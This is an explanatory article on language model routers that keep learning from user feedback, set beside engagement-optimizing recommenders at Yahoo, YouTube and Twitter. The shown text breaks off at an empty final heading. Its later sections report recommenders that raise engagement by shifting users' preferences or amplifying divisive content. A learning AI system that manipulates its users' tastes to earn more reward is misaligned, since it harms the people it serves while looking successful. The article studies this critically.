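# Language model routers that keep learning from user feedback

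## What a router is, and what changes when it keeps learning

A language model router is a small learned component that decides which language model will answer each request, before any answer exists. Services that offer several models, from cheap and fast to expensive and slow, use routers to avoid paying for the strongest model when a weaker one would do. Most operators train a router once, on recorded questions with graded answers, and don't change its parameters after release. An online router keeps updating its parameters from the outcomes of the requests it has served, which can be users' ratings, a judge's scores, costs, or some mix.

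Online routers share much of their mathematics with the recommender systems that pick news stories and videos. These recommenders often learn from engagement, meaning measured use of a product (clicks, time spent, return visits), which can differ considerably from benefit to the user. A router that learns from its users may also come to optimize engagement, rather than remaining a predictor that looks one request ahead. Whether it does depends on what kind of feedback it gets and what that feedback can change.

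### Why services route requests

Price is the plainest reason to use a router. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) routes requests among three models. The cost per request ranged from about 0.003 US cents for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to about 1.5 cents for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, roughly 530 times as much. Quality varied much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automated judge gave Llama an average of 0.793, Mistral-Large 0.923 and Gemini 0.932, though Mistral-Large cost only about one twenty-eighth as much as Gemini.

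The best model on average is also not the best on every prompt. Picking the highest-scoring of the three models for each prompt would give an average score of 0.963, well above Gemini alone. No real router can do this, because it would need all three answers first, but the figure is an upper limit for routers to aim at. The router itself adds little delay. Taberner-Miller measured 9.8 milliseconds per request, compared with about a second for a typical model call.

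A router chooses a model before any answer is written, whereas two related techniques act afterwards. A cascade tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer looks poor. A reward model scores finished answers. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a router, unlike a reward model, must choose using only the request and some facts about the models.

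A frozen router works well as long as conditions resemble those in its training data. But providers change models without renaming them, they change prices (OpenAI roughly halved the input price of GPT-4o in 2024), and new models arrive all the time. The main argument for online learning in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) is that a router trained once on labelled examples struggles to adapt to several such changes together.

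### One graded answer, or all of them

Before release, a developer can send every training prompt to every model and grade all the answers. This approach, called full information, is expensive. Bao and colleagues used 5,000 prompts and ten models, so they had to pay for and grade 50,000 answers.

After release, only one model answers each request. The router can find out how that answer went, but not what the other nine models would have written. Feedback on only the chosen option is called bandit feedback, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look the same but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives three examples of how much feedback a choice can provide. An investor who buys one stock gets full feedback because she still sees how all the others moved. A shop that makes a sale at one price gets partial feedback because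 it can infer that it would have sold at any lower price. A news site that shows one headline gets bandit feedback because it learns only whether the visitor clicked on that headline. A router is in the same position as the news site. It could see what the other models would have written only by running every model on every request, which would defeat the purpose of routing.

In practice a router gets even less feedback, because many users never rate anything. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) simulates a router that gets feedback on only a small share of its rounds. On two collections of recorded prompts, the router lost less reward with full information than with bandit feedback throughout. Bao and colleagues also found that full information did better. On a public leaderboard with a 100-point scale, their four versions trained on bandit feedback scored between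 69.8 and 70.7, while two full-information fits of the same kind of model scored 73.5 and 74.1. This gap overstates the advantage of full information, because Bao and colleagues fitted those two versions on the leaderboard's own test prompts.

The same learner does better when it sees every model's score than when it sees only the chosen model's. A router trained on partial feedback can still outperform different routers trained on full information. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router called BaRP on logs that held every model's score, but hid all the scores except the chosen model's. BaRP averaged 73.6% on held-out questions from five tasks, while GraphRouter and RouterDC, which had access to all the labels, averaged 65.4% and 63.7%. This gap isn't evidence that less information is better, because the three routers also differ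 in design and training objective.

BaRP also shows that the kind of feedback a router trains on doesn't determine whether it keeps learning. BaRP learned from bandit feedback, but it is a frozen router because its parameters don't change after training. An operator can still shift it towards cheaper or better models by changing a pair of preference weights that it takes as input, but this is a manual adjustment, not learning. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that BaRP's experiments simulate bandit feedback with static benchmark logs and involve no continuing feedback from deployment.

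### Contextual bandits and LinUCB

The contextual bandit is the standard model for learning under these conditions. In each round, the learner receives a context, picks an arm, and gets a reward for that arm alone. For a router, the context is a list of numbers describing the request, the arms are the candidate models, and the reward is the number the operator wants to maximize.

Such a learner needs to explore, which means trying arms that do not currently look best to learn more about them. A router that always chose the model that looked best could keep using a mediocre one forever because a better one had, by chance, done badly at first. However, exploration gives some users worse answers. The simplest method picks a random arm a small fraction of the time. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB for choosing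 news stories. LinUCB directs its exploration to the arms with the most uncertain estimates, and several online routers use it or build on it.

LinUCB keeps two running statistics for each arm. One is a matrix A, which records what sorts of request the arm has handled. It starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The other is a vector b, which records the same requests weighted by the rewards they earned, and it starts at zero. Each request then goes through these steps:

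1. The router turns the request into a context vector x.
2. For every arm it computes coefficients θ = A⁻¹b and from them an estimated reward, θᵀx. This is ordinary linear regression with a slight pull towards zero.
3. It adds an uncertainty bonus, α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The bonus is large when the arm has handled few requests like this one, and the weight α sets how much that counts.
4. The request goes to the arm with the highest total.
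5. When the reward r comes in, the router adds xxᵀ to the chosen arm's matrix A and r·x to its vector b. The statistics of the other arms stay as they were.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow without features, when x is 1 for every request. If we ignore the 1 that the identity matrix adds to each count, the matrix A is then the number of tries, n, and b is the sum of the rewards. The estimate is the average reward, and at bonus weight 1 the bonus is 1/√n. Suppose Model A has averaged 0.80 over 100 tries, and Model B 0.75 over 4.

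| | Tries | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Model B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| Model B, later | 44 | 0.75 | 0.151 | 0.901 |
| Model B, later still | 45 | 0.75 | 0.149 | 0.899 |

Model B gets the next request despite its lower average because four tries are too few to judge it reliably. If its average stays at 0.75, it keeps getting requests until it reaches 45 tries and loses the lead. Starting from the identity matrix changes the opening scores to 0.89 and 1.05, and Model B then loses the lead at 38 tries.

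Model B regains the lead after two more requests, because by then Model A's bonus has shrunk enough. But with these averages the router can never try Model B more than 400 times, because after 400 tries Model B's bonus is at most 0.05, too small to make up the difference between the two averages.

The choice of bonus weight matters a lot. Bao and colleagues set it to 1 in their exploring versions, while Taberner-Miller used 0.01, along with estimates from earlier data. In the example above, a weight of 0.01 would give Model A a score of 0.801 and Model B 0.755, so Model B would get no requests. The theory in Li and colleagues' paper requires a weight above 1 (about 2.4 for 95% confidence), though they add that this may be more cautious than necessary in practice and that tuning the weight may yield more reward.

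With features, uncertainty depends on the type of request. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 coding questions and none about poetry, and the context has one number for each subject. At weight 1, the model's bonus is about 0.03 on the next coding question and 1.0 on the first poetry question. The router can therefore have little uncertainty about a model in one area and still try it in another. This calculation assumes that reward is a linear function of the features. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) drops that assumption and uses a neural network to estimate reward.

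### Regret and myopia

Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it lost by not knowing the best arm from the start. Slivkins defines it, for the case without contexts, as

R(T) = μ*·T − Σ μ(aₜ)

where T is the number of rounds, μ* is the true average reward of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is the true average of the arm chosen in round t. With contexts, Li and colleagues compare each choice with the best arm for that particular request. If 0.80 and 0.75 are the true averages in the example, then the 41 requests that take Model B from 4 tries to 45 cost 41 × 0.05, or about 2 points of regret. That is what it costs to check whether Model B was better than its first four answers suggested.

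Some regret is unavoidable, so theorists study how fast it grows. An algorithm that tries every arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the apparent winner has regret that grows roughly as T^(2/3), if the number of tries suits the length of the run. For LinUCB, Li and colleagues state a bound that grows roughly as √T, provided the set of arms stays fixed and rewards are linear. In both cases, the average regret per request shrinks towards zero.

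However, regret measures the router against the best model for the requests that actually came in. If poor routing drove away everyone with hard questions, regret would be calculated only on the easy questions that remained and would not include the loss of those users.

Reinforcement learning, the wider field that includes bandits, can account for such effects. It values a choice by the sum of the rewards that follow it, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of future rewards. When γ is 0, only the first term is left and the learner is myopic, meaning that it optimizes the reward of the present decision and ignores later effects. A contextual bandit is myopic in this sense because it treats each round as separate.

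In Wei and colleagues' formula, the prompts come from a fixed distribution, so the choice of model doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The router therefore gets the largest total reward by picking the model with the highest expected reward every time. This can be easy to miss because they state the goal as the largest cumulative reward, as papers on routing tend to do.

Exploration does serve later requests in one respect, because a router that sends Model B 41 requests in a row gives up reward now for better estimates of the arms, which it can use later. But the exploration bonus doesn't account for what a user will ask tomorrow or whether she will come back.

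### Three loops under one name

Taberner-Miller describes ParetoBandit as a closed-loop system. "Closed-loop" can refer to three different properties, and a router can have some without the others.

In the learning loop, outcomes change the router's parameters. LinUCB does this in step 5, where it uses the reward to update the statistics of one arm, so the next request may go to a different arm.

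The spending loop adjusts the router's penalty on expensive models based on recent spending. In ParetoBandit, the operator sets a ceiling on the average cost per request. The penalty rises when recent spending exceeds the ceiling and falls when spending drops below it. This loop needs no user feedback and could work just as well with fixed quality estimates.

In the user loop, the router's choices change what users ask and which users stay. Someone who gets a weak answer from a cheap model may rephrase the question, ask only simple questions from then on, or cancel the subscription. Researchers call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's future inputs caused by the system's own choices. The loop can arise without anyone designing it, and LinUCB's formulas include no term for it. It can occur with a frozen router as well as an online one, because users react to the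 answers they get whether or not the router learns from their reactions.

The user loop cannot run in most published experiments. All of Taberner-Miller's tests of ParetoBandit used a fixed table of recorded prompts and scores, which the paper lists as a limitation. How well the router handled one prompt had no effect on which prompt came next. ParetoBandit's results are therefore evidence about the learning loop and the spending loop, but not about the user loop.

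The learning loop and the user loop can also have unintended effects together. Suppose half of a service's users rate a cheap model's answers at 0.9 and the other half rate them at 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If the unhappy half leaves, new ratings average 0.9, so an online router raises its estimate of the cheap model and may send it more traffic, although the answers have not improved. The router did not choose models to make users leave, and its updates did not credit it for the departures. Its average reward rose while the service lost half its users, which is close to the opposite of optimizing engagement. A user loop alone therefore does not make a router an engagement optimizer. That also depends on what the reward measures and whether some part of the system is rewarded for the later effects of routing on users.

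### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a news page, a research router and ChatGPT.

1. Does it update after release? The training method does not settle this, as BaRP shows. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* describes a router called MixLLM that does update: feedback on the chosen model changes that model's predictors. OrcaRouter can run either way, and the version that Bao and colleagues entered on the leaderboard ran frozen.

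2. What does its reward measure? OrcaRouter's default reward is quality, minus 0.4 times cost, minus 0.3 times delay, minus penalties for failures, with the first three scaled to run from 0 to 1. But "quality" can come from a benchmark's answer key, from a check that the operator writes, from another model acting as judge, or from users. The formula is the same in each case and the incentive is quite different. A thumbs-up measures approval of one answer. A return visit measures engagement.

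3. Do its choices alter later inputs? In replay evaluation, where the router runs on a fixed table of recorded prompts and scores, they cannot. In a live product they probably do to some extent, and then it matters how large the effect is and whether anybody has measured it.

4. Does anything in the system earn credit for those later effects? A myopic router does not. The credit can enter from outside the router, though, through an outer loop: a process that selects or tunes learners by their results, such as an A/B test between two versions. If a company keeps whichever version brings more people back, then it is selecting for return visits, even if each version only ever learned from the request in front of it.

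5. How much can its actions do? A router picks from a short list, three models in Taberner-Miller's main experiments and ten in Bao and colleagues'. It does not write a word of the answer, so its influence on users can be no larger than the differences between the models on the list. If those models all behave much alike, even a badly chosen reward can do little through the router. If one of them flatters people and the others do not, a router that learns from thumbs-up has something to select.

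## Recommenders at Yahoo, YouTube and Twitter: what optimizing engagement means

Recommender systems are the clearest examples of optimizing engagement, because companies have run them on very large numbers of people and published some of the results. They differ in what they count as success, such as a click, minutes watched or a reply, and in how long after a recommendation they keep counting. A system can optimize engagement over a few seconds or a few days, but only the longer period gives it an incentive to account for how its choices affect people later.

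### Yahoo's front page: one click at a time

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, the Today Module, featured one story from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. Li and colleagues used LinUCB to pick that story for each visitor. The reward was 1 if the visitor clicked on the story and 0 if she didn't, so the average reward was the click-through rate. The reward didn't depend on whether she read to the end, found the story worthwhile or came back the next day. The context consisted of a constant and five numbers measuring how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers.

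Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a log instead of live visitors. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, Yahoo had picked the featured story at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Li and colleagues replayed these visits one at a time. If the algorithm picked the story that the visitor had actually seen, they counted the visit and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they discarded the visit, because the log held only bandit feedback. With K stories in the pool, only about one visit in K is kept, so the log had to be large. It held about 4.7 million visits from 1 May for tuning and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May for the evaluation (the paper's abstract says over 33 million). Router tests on benchmark tables don't need to discard data this way, because the tables hold a score for every model.

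The table gives click-through rates as multiples of the rate for random picks. They come from simulated deployment, in which the system always shows the story with the highest current estimate. Epsilon-greedy explores by occasionally picking a story at random.

| Algorithm | Visitor features? | Learning from the full log | Learning from 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
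| Uncertainty bonus only | No | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Yes | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some coefficients shared across stories | Yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The paper's headline result is a 12.5% gain in clicks for LinUCB, which scored 1.795, over plain epsilon-greedy, which scored 1.596. Most of that gain came from personalization. Epsilon-greedy with the same visitor features gained 10.8%, and the uncertainty bonus without features gained nothing. With 1% of the data, the bonus helped more than the features. The bonus alone gained 9.7%, the features alone gained 2.3%, and the version of LinUCB that shares coefficients gained 20.1%. An online router is probably closer to the 1% case, since so few users rate anything.

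Replay is unbiased only if each visit is an independent draw from the same population. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) calls this a reasonable approximation for Yahoo's visitors. But the assumption also rules out the user loop, in which recommendations affect later visits. If LinUCB had learned to favour misleading headlines and annoyed readers had stopped visiting, the replay would have shown the extra clicks but not the lost visits.

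### YouTube: crediting later watching to an earlier choice

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that counts engagement over a longer period. It picks candidates from a catalogue of millions of videos, and a separate model then ranks them. After release, it trains continuously on new logs, which reach it within a day.

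The system uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a past choice more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. For a video a that the system recommended to a user in state s (a summary of her history), the update is

Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Rₜ is the sum of the rewards from that choice onwards, discounted by γ. π(a | s) is the probability of recommending that video, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make it more likely. The reward at each step depends on what the user did, and is 0 if she didn't click on the recommendation. Chen and colleagues added up these rewards over 4 to 10 hours.

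Suppose people watch video A for 10 minutes, then something else for 2 minutes, and leave. If they start with video B instead, they watch it for 6 minutes and then something else for 8. A myopic learner prefers A, by 10 to 6. With γ at 0.9, A is worth 11.8 and B is worth 13.2, so the learner prefers B. The quantity to maximize now includes what the user does next, which LinUCB's formulas leave out. B earns the same credit whether it leads to more watching by introducing people to a subject they enjoy or by ending on a cliffhanger.

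Chen and colleagues' live tests don't show what the longer horizon contributed, because the test and control versions always used the same reward. The tests were mostly about how to learn from logs that earlier recommenders produced. In one simulation, ten items had rewards from 1 to 10, and the worst item appeared most often in the log and the best least often. Without a correction, the learner chooses each item with a probability proportional to its reward times its frequency in the log. By that formula it would pick the best and worst items equally often, about 4.5% each. The correction multiplies each update by the new policy's probability of making the logged choice, divided by the old policy's. With this correction, the learner found the best item.

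On live traffic, this correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the top-ranked videos. It had no significant effect on viewing time, though people watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing a page of videos rather than one, raised viewing time by 0.85% but reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains do not add up to a total because each version became the control for the next.

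Chen and colleagues describe their goal as users' long-term satisfaction, and they take the 0.53% rise as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. That reading is generous, because the reward and the results are all measures of use, and the next test counted as a success even though people watched fewer videos. More viewing may well mean more enjoyment, but these tests did not measure whether it does.

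Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, did compare the two horizons on live users. Their method, SlateQ, estimates a long-term value Q for each video in a slate, meaning the list that a user sees at one time. When a user clicks on video i, the training target for its value is

r + γ · Σⱼ P(j | s′) · Q(s′, j)

The first term is the immediate engagement. The second is the discounted value of the next slate, which weights the value of each video j by the chance that the user, now in state s′, will click on it. Since these values already include the value of the slate after that, credit can pass back through a series of visits. The discount depends on the time between visits. If γ is 0.9 per day, engagement two days later counts for 0.81 of its value.

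Ie and colleagues ran SlateQ, which optimizes long-term engagement, on the YouTube homepage for a small fraction of users for three weeks. The control was YouTube's production ranker, which scored videos by their expected immediate engagement. Both models had the same network design and inputs, and SlateQ kept the other predictions that went into the score. Users who got SlateQ had more engagement time per session, and the gain was consistent and statistically significant over the three weeks. This is good evidence that recommendations affect later behaviour in ways that a learner can use. The result doesn't show whether users were more satisfied, because the experiment both optimized and measured engagement.

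Turning a myopic recommender into a long-term one also took surprisingly little work. Ie and colleagues reused the existing logs, features and serving system, and mainly changed the number that the network learned to predict. A company that runs a myopic router and keeps records of whole conversations could lengthen the router's horizon in much the same way, by changing its training target without rebuilding the system.

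One weakness of Chen and colleagues' correction is that it adjusts for the current choice but not for later ones. The later viewing credited to a video happened while an older policy was picking what to show. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also maximizes discounted reward over a series of interactions, but multiplies the probability ratios across several steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of three choices, the weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Such products can become very large or very small and make learning unstable, which is why Chen and colleagues dropped the later ratios.

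### Twitter: immediate engagement is enough

A recommender can optimize engagement without any of this machinery. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's ranker as of April 2023. It predicted ten types of engagement with each tweet, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering for at least two minutes. These four are reactions to the tweet in front of the user, not return visits, so on this description the ranker mainly predicted immediate engagement. Even so, Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one.

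Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranker in February 2023, before Twitter became X. They recruited 806 users in the United States, and a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each one. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without being told to engage with them. Comparing the ranked tweets with the chronological ones separates the ranker's effect from people's choice of whom to follow.

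Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied across the chronological feed. Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and were more hostile towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They left readers angrier (0.27) and with a worse view of those opponents (−0.17). Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75.

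For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). So the ranker raised time on the platform while picking political tweets that people said they wanted less.

Replacing engagement with stated preferences had its own drawback, because it showed people fewer tweets from their political opponents. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person wanted to see them, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly for this reason. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

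A/B tests may have acted as an outer loop that rewarded the ranker for later effects, since platforms use them to find rankers that keep users coming back. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because pleasant feelings seemed likely to bring users back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the results did not support. Readers felt more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The audit cannot show how much of this came from the ten predictions and how much from years of choosing between versions.

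The study was also a snapshot, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The effects on readers may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' polarization over up to three months.

A router with a myopic update rule can still optimize engagement. If an operator rewarded the router for every follow-up message, it would optimize engagement from its first update. The myopic rule only removes any reward for choosing a model that does worse now in order to increase engagement later.

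### Does a longer horizon make things worse for users?

A recommender rewarded for later engagement can increase it by changing what people like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how in a simulation. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. Users' tastes drift towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

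Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the current step and another to maximize it over the whole interaction. They measured engagement by the tastes users had at the time, then evaluated the same choices by the tastes users had started with and by those they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random.

| Total value of users' choices | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, with penalty |
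|---|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had about zero value when judged by users' original tastes. It had moved users' tastes to a part of the circle where they were easier to satisfy. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction but less strongly, so myopia reduced the problem in this simulation without removing it. Krueger and colleagues used a toy news recommender to study when a myopic learner will still act on incentives to change its users.

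The last column shows a long-horizon recommender whose objective also included the two other measures. It produced somewhat less engagement but stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues also evaluated the recommenders using a user model trained only on logged choices. Its scores were inaccurate, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the recommenders in the same order as scores based on the true simulated tastes. A company could in principle run such a check before release.

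Both recommenders chose from only six mixes of content, so having few options, as a router does, is no protection in itself.

A simulation like this cannot show how strong the effect is in real people. Carroll and colleagues took the rule for how tastes change from economic theory, and they chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would gain by shifting preferences. They acknowledge that not all real settings have this property. The simulation does show that a long-horizon learner will shift preferences when it gains by doing so.

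A longer horizon can also favour users. In one of Ie and colleagues' simulations, the long-term recommender got more engagement than the myopic one and also suggested items of higher average quality (−0.42 against −0.51 on the simulator's scale). Milli and colleagues mention work by Agarwal and colleagues that treats return visits as a sign of what people value on reflection, whereas clicks may be impulsive. Someone who regrets an hour of videos may stay away the next day, so optimizing for return visits can discourage recommendations that people regret following. Longer horizons should help users if they come back mostly because the service was useful, but harm them if they come back mostly because of habit or altered tastes. The YouTube tests cannot show which is the case because they measured use and not preferences, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured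 how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

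## RouteLLM and OrcaRouter: routers trained before release

Unlike YouTube's recommender, which kept learning from its users after release, a frozen router is trained only before release. RouteLLM, from 2024, is the usual example, and later papers often use it as a baseline.

### RouteLLM: a prediction and a threshold

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) reduced routing to a choice between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. The main training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. About 80,000 votes covered 64 models, so each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes on average. To get enough comparisons, Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They kept the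 prompts and the winners but left out the answers, which a router can't see.

From these votes the router learns to predict the probability that the strong model would win on a prompt q. It then applies a threshold α:

send q to the strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, and otherwise to the weak one.

Suppose the router predicts 0.7 for a request to prove a theorem and 0.3 for a request to write a birthday message. With α at 0.5, only the theorem request goes to the strong model. With α at 0.2, both do. The operator controls the share of expensive calls by choosing α.

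The RouteLLM version that did best on open-ended questions uses matrix factorization, a method from recommender systems. A film recommender of this kind learns a list of numbers for each user and each film and combines them into a predicted rating. RouteLLM replaces the user with the prompt and the film with the model. The difference between the two models' scores gives the probability that the strong one wins.

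Ong and colleagues tested their routers on GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, and measured what share of calls had to go to GPT-4 to recover half the quality gap between the two. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, random routing needed 49%. Matrix factorization needed 25% when trained on votes alone. Adding about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700, reduced that to 13%.

The headline saving of 3.66 times is the ratio of 49.03% to 13.40%, so it compares the router with random routing, not with GPT-4 alone. At the paper's 2024 prices ($24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral), sending 13.4% of requests to GPT-4 would cost about a seventh as much as sending all of them, if requests are of similar length. The router kept 95% of GPT-4's score, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Mixtral alone was already close. The router scored 8.8 out of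 10 against GPT-4's 9.3. Since 8.8 is halfway between the two models' scores, Mixtral must have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score for 1% of the price. On two other benchmarks the saving was only 1.4 to 1.5 times. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) adds that the dollars saved by sending fewer requests to the stronger model depend on the prices of the two models used, so these savings are specific to the models of 2024.

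Routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes also did poorly on other kinds of question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they did about as well as random routing. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, cut the share of GPT-4 calls the best router needed from 45% to 35%.

The same routers also worked on models that were not in their training data. For Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, the matrix factorization router recovered 80% of the quality gap by sending 36% of calls to the stronger model, while random routing needed to send 72%. A frozen router can therefore stay useful when the models change, although *Smart Model Routing* notes that it transfers less well when the questions that separate the new models differ from those that separated the old ones.

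RouteLLM learned from human preferences before release and doesn't keep learning from its users' feedback. Even if a user rates an answer badly, RouteLLM sends the next user with the same question to the same model.

### Reinforcement learning before release

Some routers learn by trial and error and are still frozen. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish reinforcement learning that shapes a router during training from bandit methods that update it in deployment. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, used the training-time kind. Their router is itself a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which can answer a question directly or call one of a dozen others, so it stretches the usual definition of a router. Its reward for a task is

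R = success × (K − wC)

where success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, C is the total cost and w is the weight on cost. Take K as 1 and w as 0.5, with costs between 0 and 1. A model that costs 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.54. One that costs 0.8 and succeeds 95% of the time has 0.57, so it is worth the extra money. When every model fails, the reward is 0 at any price, and the router has no reason to save money on a hopeless question. OrcaRouter's reward does give it a reason, because it subtracts cost whether the answer is right or wrong.

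Training raised the small model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 57% to 83%. GPT-5, routing among the same models, reached 84% at about nine times the cost. But GPT-5-nano, a cheap model with no training as a router, reached 82% for a little over half of xRouter's cost. It was cheaper than xRouter on all eight benchmarks in that comparison, and its accuracy was never more than six points higher or lower. Qian and colleagues had also hoped the router would learn to switch models partway through a task or refine one model's work with another's, but they report that it mostly picked a model and formatted the reply.

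Like YouTube's recommenders, xRouter can get credit for the later effects of its choices, but only within a single task of at most three turns. There was no user during training who could leave or come back. In *Router-R1*, Zhang, Feng and You (2025) trained a similar router on 14,000 questions for at most 225 steps, with up to four model calls per question. They set the weight on cost to zero in their main experiment, so the router learned only to give correct answers in the required format. An operator can add a new model by describing it in the router's prompt, which changes the router's behavior without changing its parameters.

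### Retraining as a slow feedback loop

Operators usually replace a frozen router eventually. *LLMRank* (2025) notes that many routers need full retraining when new models arrive, and Ong and colleagues recommend that operators collect some data from their own setting. If that data comes from deployment logs, users' reactions to one version of the router shape the next, so the router learns across versions even though each one is frozen. LinUCB can change its choice after one request, while a router retrained monthly takes a month. YouTube's recommender, whose new logs arrived within a day, falls in between.

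Retraining on a slow schedule can make it easier to optimize for engagement. When a bandit updates seconds after an answer, nobody knows yet whether the user will return the next week. By the time of a monthly retraining, the operator knows this for most of the logged requests and could use return visits as the reward.

Learning from logs is also difficult because they hold only bandit feedback, meaning they record how the chosen model did but not how the others would have done. Suppose the old router sent easy coding questions to a cheap model, which solved 90% of them, and hard ones to a strong model, which solved 70%. A new router that can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones would rate the cheap model as better at coding. A router that can distinguish them avoids this mistake, but the logs still contain no results for the cheap model on hard questions.

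Moslem and Kelleher describe work by Tsiourvas and colleagues that corrects for this selection with a doubly robust estimator. It starts with a predicted reward for each model. For the model that answered, it adds the prediction error divided by the probability that the old router would choose that model. Suppose the prediction for the cheap model is 0.6, its true reward is always 1, and the old router picked it one time in ten. The estimate is then 0.6 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.6 when it was picked and 0.6 otherwise, which averages to the true reward of 1. "Doubly robust" means that the average is correct if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. But if the old router never picked the cheap model for such questions, the probability is zero and the log contains no rewards that could correct the prediction. A frozen router that always takes its top choice produces such a log, so an operator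 who plans to retrain needs to add some random choices.

### OrcaRouter: one router, two modes

Bao and colleagues built OrcaRouter to run either frozen or updating. It gives LinUCB 424 numbers about each request. Of these, 40 are hand-designed features, such as length and type of task, and 384 come from a model that turns sentences into vectors.

With the default weights (1.0 for quality, 0.4 for cost and 0.3 for delay), a perfect answer at half the maximum cost and half the maximum delay gets a reward of 1 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.65. An answer graded 0.7 that is almost free and instant gets about 0.70, so OrcaRouter would rank the worse answer higher. A rate-limited call loses another 0.5, and badly formatted output loses 0.3. The operator sets the maximum cost and delay, and a call that exceeds either limit is penalized as if it had just reached it.

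Before release OrcaRouter gets a warm start from full information on a training set. The coefficients for model a are

θₐ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀrₐ

Each row of X describes one prompt, rₐ holds the rewards for model a's answers, and λ sets how strongly the estimates are pulled towards zero. All the models answered the same prompts, so only rₐ differs between them. They therefore begin deployment with the same uncertainty bonus, and the first request goes to the model with the highest estimate. The bonuses affect which model is chosen only once some models have served more requests than others.

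In frozen mode OrcaRouter drops the bonus and keeps the coefficients fixed. In updating mode it uses the full LinUCB rule.

### The RouterArena scores

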